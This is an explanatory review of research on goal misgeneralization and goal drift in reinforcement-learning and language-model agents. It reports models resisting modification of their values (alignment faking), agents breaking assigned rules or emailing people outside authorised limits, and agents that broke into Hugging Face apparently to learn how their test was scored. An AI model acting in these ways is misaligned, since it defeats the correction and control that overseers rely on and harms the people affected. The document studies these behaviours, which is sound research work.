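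They tried the method on paths they had constructed in a small grid. It gave a 0.9999 probability that an agent had produced a path leading straight to where the goal used to be, and a probability of about 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. But the devices in this comparison could respond only to the kind of square in front of them. A network that takes a whole maze as input and follows a simple rule for approaching keys could easily pass as an agent. The result therefore depends on which devices the comparison allows. The researchers did not apply the method to the agent in the key maze.

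The experiment also doesn't show that a means became independent of its end through practice, because the agent may never have aimed at chests. The researchers could have checked this by testing copies of the network saved at different stages of training, as Schulz and Scheuber suggest for habits. If early copies ignored useless keys and later ones collected them, keys would have started as a means.

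### One agent, two proxies

A trained system may have no single goal to identify. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent ran through a video-game level to reach a coin, which in training always lay against the wall at the far right. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimate was high at the end wall whether or not the coin was there, so it had learned to value the wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, the agent should have stopped at the wall or turned back to it. Instead, it passed through the wall and kept running in all 114 cases, which suggests the actor had simply learned to move right.

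More varied training can remove such a proxy. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. A second proxy was harder to remove. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept relying on that location when the cheese moved around within that region, until the region became quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes which mazes in a later version of keys and chests distinguish an agent rewarded only for chests from one rewarded for both keys and chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the two would behave mostly alike, except that the agent rewarded for both would collect some keys too early. With 10 keys and 3 chests, that agent would make long detours for keys. A designer who wants the network to learn the difference has to include mazes of the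 second kind in training.

A system can also mistake a means for an end when it learns a reward from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues argue that common methods of learning rewards this way fail to separate the two. They show with a simple example that the result can be very bad, because an agent rewarded for reaching states that people value may not do the task as people do.

Suppose a courier robot is at a door with the key, one step from a delivery worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of that state is 10. If the learner treats this value as a reward for being in the state, the robot can collect 10 at every step by staying there, which is worth $10/(1 - 0.9) = 100$. Delivering earns only 10 and ends the task, so the robot never opens the door.

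### A goal in words

An agent built on a language model usually gets its goal from instructions written in words. These instructions are part of the model's context, the text it works from, which also includes the messages it has received and its own earlier actions. The model's weights are the numbers that training has adjusted, and they normally stay the same while the agent works. Goal drift occurs when the agent's behaviour gradually departs from the goal in its instructions.

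Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift by having language models manage the shares of an imaginary fund. They gave the agent standing instructions at the start of its context to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or, in other runs, to maximise profit. In each simulated quarter, the agent read news, looked up emissions and bought or sold shares. Shares in low-emission companies grew much more slowly than the others, so the agent could not serve both goals.

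In one set of runs, the agent had either profit or low emissions as its goal and received investors' emails and news articles supporting the other goal, with no instruction to adopt it. Final drift scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

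In a second set of runs, the agent's final goal was low emissions, but it had a subgoal of first maximising profit until the fund reached $5 billion, so that it could make larger environmental investments. It then had to notice for itself that the fund had reached the target, sell its high-emission shares and buy low-emission ones. The researchers set this first phase to last between 2 and 64 steps, then watched the agent for ten more steps for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system permanently adopts an instrumental goal such as making money, as Mill's miser did.

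They used two measures, one for what the agent bought and one for what it failed to sell:

$$G_{\text{actions}} = \phi_b - \phi_e \qquad\qquad G_{\text{inaction}} = \psi_e - \psi_b$$

Here $\phi$ is the fraction of its available money that the agent put into low-emission stocks, and $\psi$ is the fraction of its final portfolio that was still in high-emission stocks. $e$ marks the run under test, and $b$ marks a baseline run with no profit phase and no pressure. A negative result counts as 0. For example, if the agent puts 80 percent of its money into low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60 percent in the test, its drift through actions is 0.2.

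| Model | Behaviour after the profit phase | Goal it stated at the end, with added pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No drift through actions in 240 runs, and very little through inaction | Always low emissions |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Without pressure, bought almost correctly but sold too little, especially after long phases | Sometimes a mixed goal or profit |
| GPT-4o | Without pressure, drifted more than Haiku on both measures after 32 and 64 steps | A mixed goal or profit, less often than Haiku |
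| GPT-4o mini | Drifted substantially after 16 steps, even without pressure | A mixed goal or profit in most runs |

The comparison between models is weaker than it would be with 20 independent runs per condition. All 20 runs for each model continued from the same record of the profit phase, so an odd decision in that record could affect all of them.

### Why the agents drifted

Drift grew with the length of the profit phase. To test whether this was because the instructions were too far back in the context, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token (a word or piece of a word). Almost all the drift scores fell well below their earlier level, which makes distance an unlikely explanation.

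The researchers then kept the incoming messages but replaced everything the agent did during the phase with random strings. Agents did worse afterwards the more of these strings their context contained, and models that had drifted a lot before tended to do badly in this test too. The researchers concluded that the agents were continuing the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

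A model that keeps writing random strings has presumably not come to value them. The same tendency could make it keep buying oil shares after the profit phase, which would be closer to a habit than to a new end. GPT-4o mini's statements that it was aiming at profit seem to count against this, but a model that continues patterns may also describe itself in a way that fits the pattern.

Later experiments give even less reason to blame the subgoal for the drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the share-trading task with newer models. Under 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift. The newer models then took over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, with its whole history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued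 to drift. Models that reason at length before acting generally did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

These models had not practised the steps or paid for them. They picked up the drift by reading about what another agent had done.

In a further experiment, an agent spent 15 steps maximising profit as its only goal, and the researchers then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the reasoning version of Claude usually succeeded. So past behaviour can keep an agent pursuing an old goal whether that goal was an end in itself, as here, or a means to another.

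Some apparent drift came from the wording of the task. In one of the takeover experiments, GPT-5 mini fell short of the goal until the instructions stated that it had to use its entire budget, including the shares it already held. It then followed the goal perfectly. Drift also depended on the task. When Menon and colleagues instructed agents to rank emergency room patients and put insured patients first, most of the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Qwen3-235B was the main exception.

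### Values that compete with the instructions

An agent may also depart from its instructions because training has given it other aims. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule.

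When the rule put speed before security and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of its ten runs at first, but in all ten by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it rarely broke the rule. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave up a rule against anonymising users' records more readily than a rule requiring it. Under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 more readily gave up the rule requiring anonymisation.

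Fixed values could explain much of this. Suppose an agent values obeying the rule at 5 and avoiding the security risk at 3. After several comments about auditors and breaches, it may raise its estimate of the risk to 6 and break the rule, even though it cares about obedience and security as much as before. The researchers would correctly record drift away from the instructions, but the agent may have had both ends from the beginning.

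Vague instructions leave more room for such aims. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports on agents that searched a list of contacts and emailed some of them. Under pressure, agents with a clearly stated purpose dropped at least one authorised limit from their searches in all 15 runs, but emailed people outside the limits in only 2. With more pressure, they sent such emails in 4 runs. With the same pressure and a vague purpose, agents did so in 13. The searches alone would suggest that all the agents had abandoned their task, while the emails alone would not show how close they came to doing so.

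### Contexts and weights

In all these experiments with language models, the change took place within a context. The weights stayed the same, so a copy with a clean context would start again from its original instructions. Mill's miser can't recover his old attitude to money so easily. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this difference by leaving the working models' weights unchanged and training a separate agent to steer the models back when they drift.

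The agent that collected keys is the opposite case. Its attraction to keys was in its weights, so it appeared in every new maze, and only more training could have removed it. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested was also drawn to useless keys, and it is probably the same kind of case if they are right that the attraction came from training.

Goal drift passes from one context to another when an agent reads a record of an earlier run. If developers trained a model on such records, the drift might also pass into its weights, though none of these experiments tested this.

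### Longer tasks and newer models

The newest results, from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), come from much longer tasks. Coding agents built 3D games from an empty folder, in runs that averaged about 1,000 model calls. The researchers divided each run's logs into quarters, sampled operations from each, and had a language model judge whether each operation still served the task.

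Over whole runs, it judged that 99.7 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled operations served the task, compared with 100 percent of GPT-6 Astra's and 96.1 percent of Kimi K3's. These shares showed no sign of declining over time. On the largest games, Kimi K3 scored lowest in the first quarter, at 84.5 percent, and reached 96.2 percent in the last. In most of its lapses, it broke a rule about how to work, such as by writing code when it was supposed only to plan.

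The agents did depart from their plans. On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations that followed its original plan fell from 100 percent to 91.4 percent in the last quarter, but every sampled operation still served the game. Nearly all the unplanned work was useful, and much of it had been approved after the agent wrote the plan. This is subgoal revision, but a test that compared the agent's work only with its original plan would have counted it as drift.

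These runs suggest that length alone no longer causes much drift in the strongest agents, at least on a task where each step is visibly part of the product. The runs contained no emails or comments arguing for a different goal, so they don't show whether the same models would resist that pressure.

It is not always easy to tell whether a step serves the task. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent fixing a fault in a login system. If it also updates a related security library, it is refining the task, but if it starts to speed up unrelated database queries, it has drifted. Many cases fall between these two. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers still have no general criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift.

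A suspicious step does not reveal the agent's goal. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested how often agents take the kinds of steps that Bostrom expects to be useful for almost any goal. The agents rarely took them, and their behaviour depended on whether the step was useful for the task, as we would expect if they treated it as a means. The paper cautions that this doesn't establish a motive, and that an agent's written reasoning doesn't give direct access to one either. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. This does not show that a subgoal had displaced the task.

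### Protecting values from retraining

Values stored in a model's weights can change only if someone retrains the model. Arike and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ryan Greenblatt and others, which found that language models sometimes try to prevent their values from being modified, without being instructed to.

According to the theoretical case for goal preservation, a model protects its values as a means, so that it can act on them later. But it might also protect them as an end in itself. A variant of the devaluation test could separate the two. Developers would convince a model that they will delete it right after retraining, before anyone can use it. Keeping its values would then achieve nothing later, so a model that protected them only as a means should stop resisting. If it still resists, it may value keeping them as an end in itself, or it may be repeating behavior it learned from human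 writing about people who stand by their principles.

Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues compared a range of models in 2025 to find out why some protect their values and others don't. Most showed little of this behaviour. Where it was clearest, the models seemed to be protecting their values both for their own sake and so that they could keep acting on them later.

Why a model protects its values matters for attempts to build systems that accept correction. Hudson's proof assumes an original goal that places no value on its own content. A model can meet that condition if it protects its values only for what they will achieve, but not if it protects them for their own sake.
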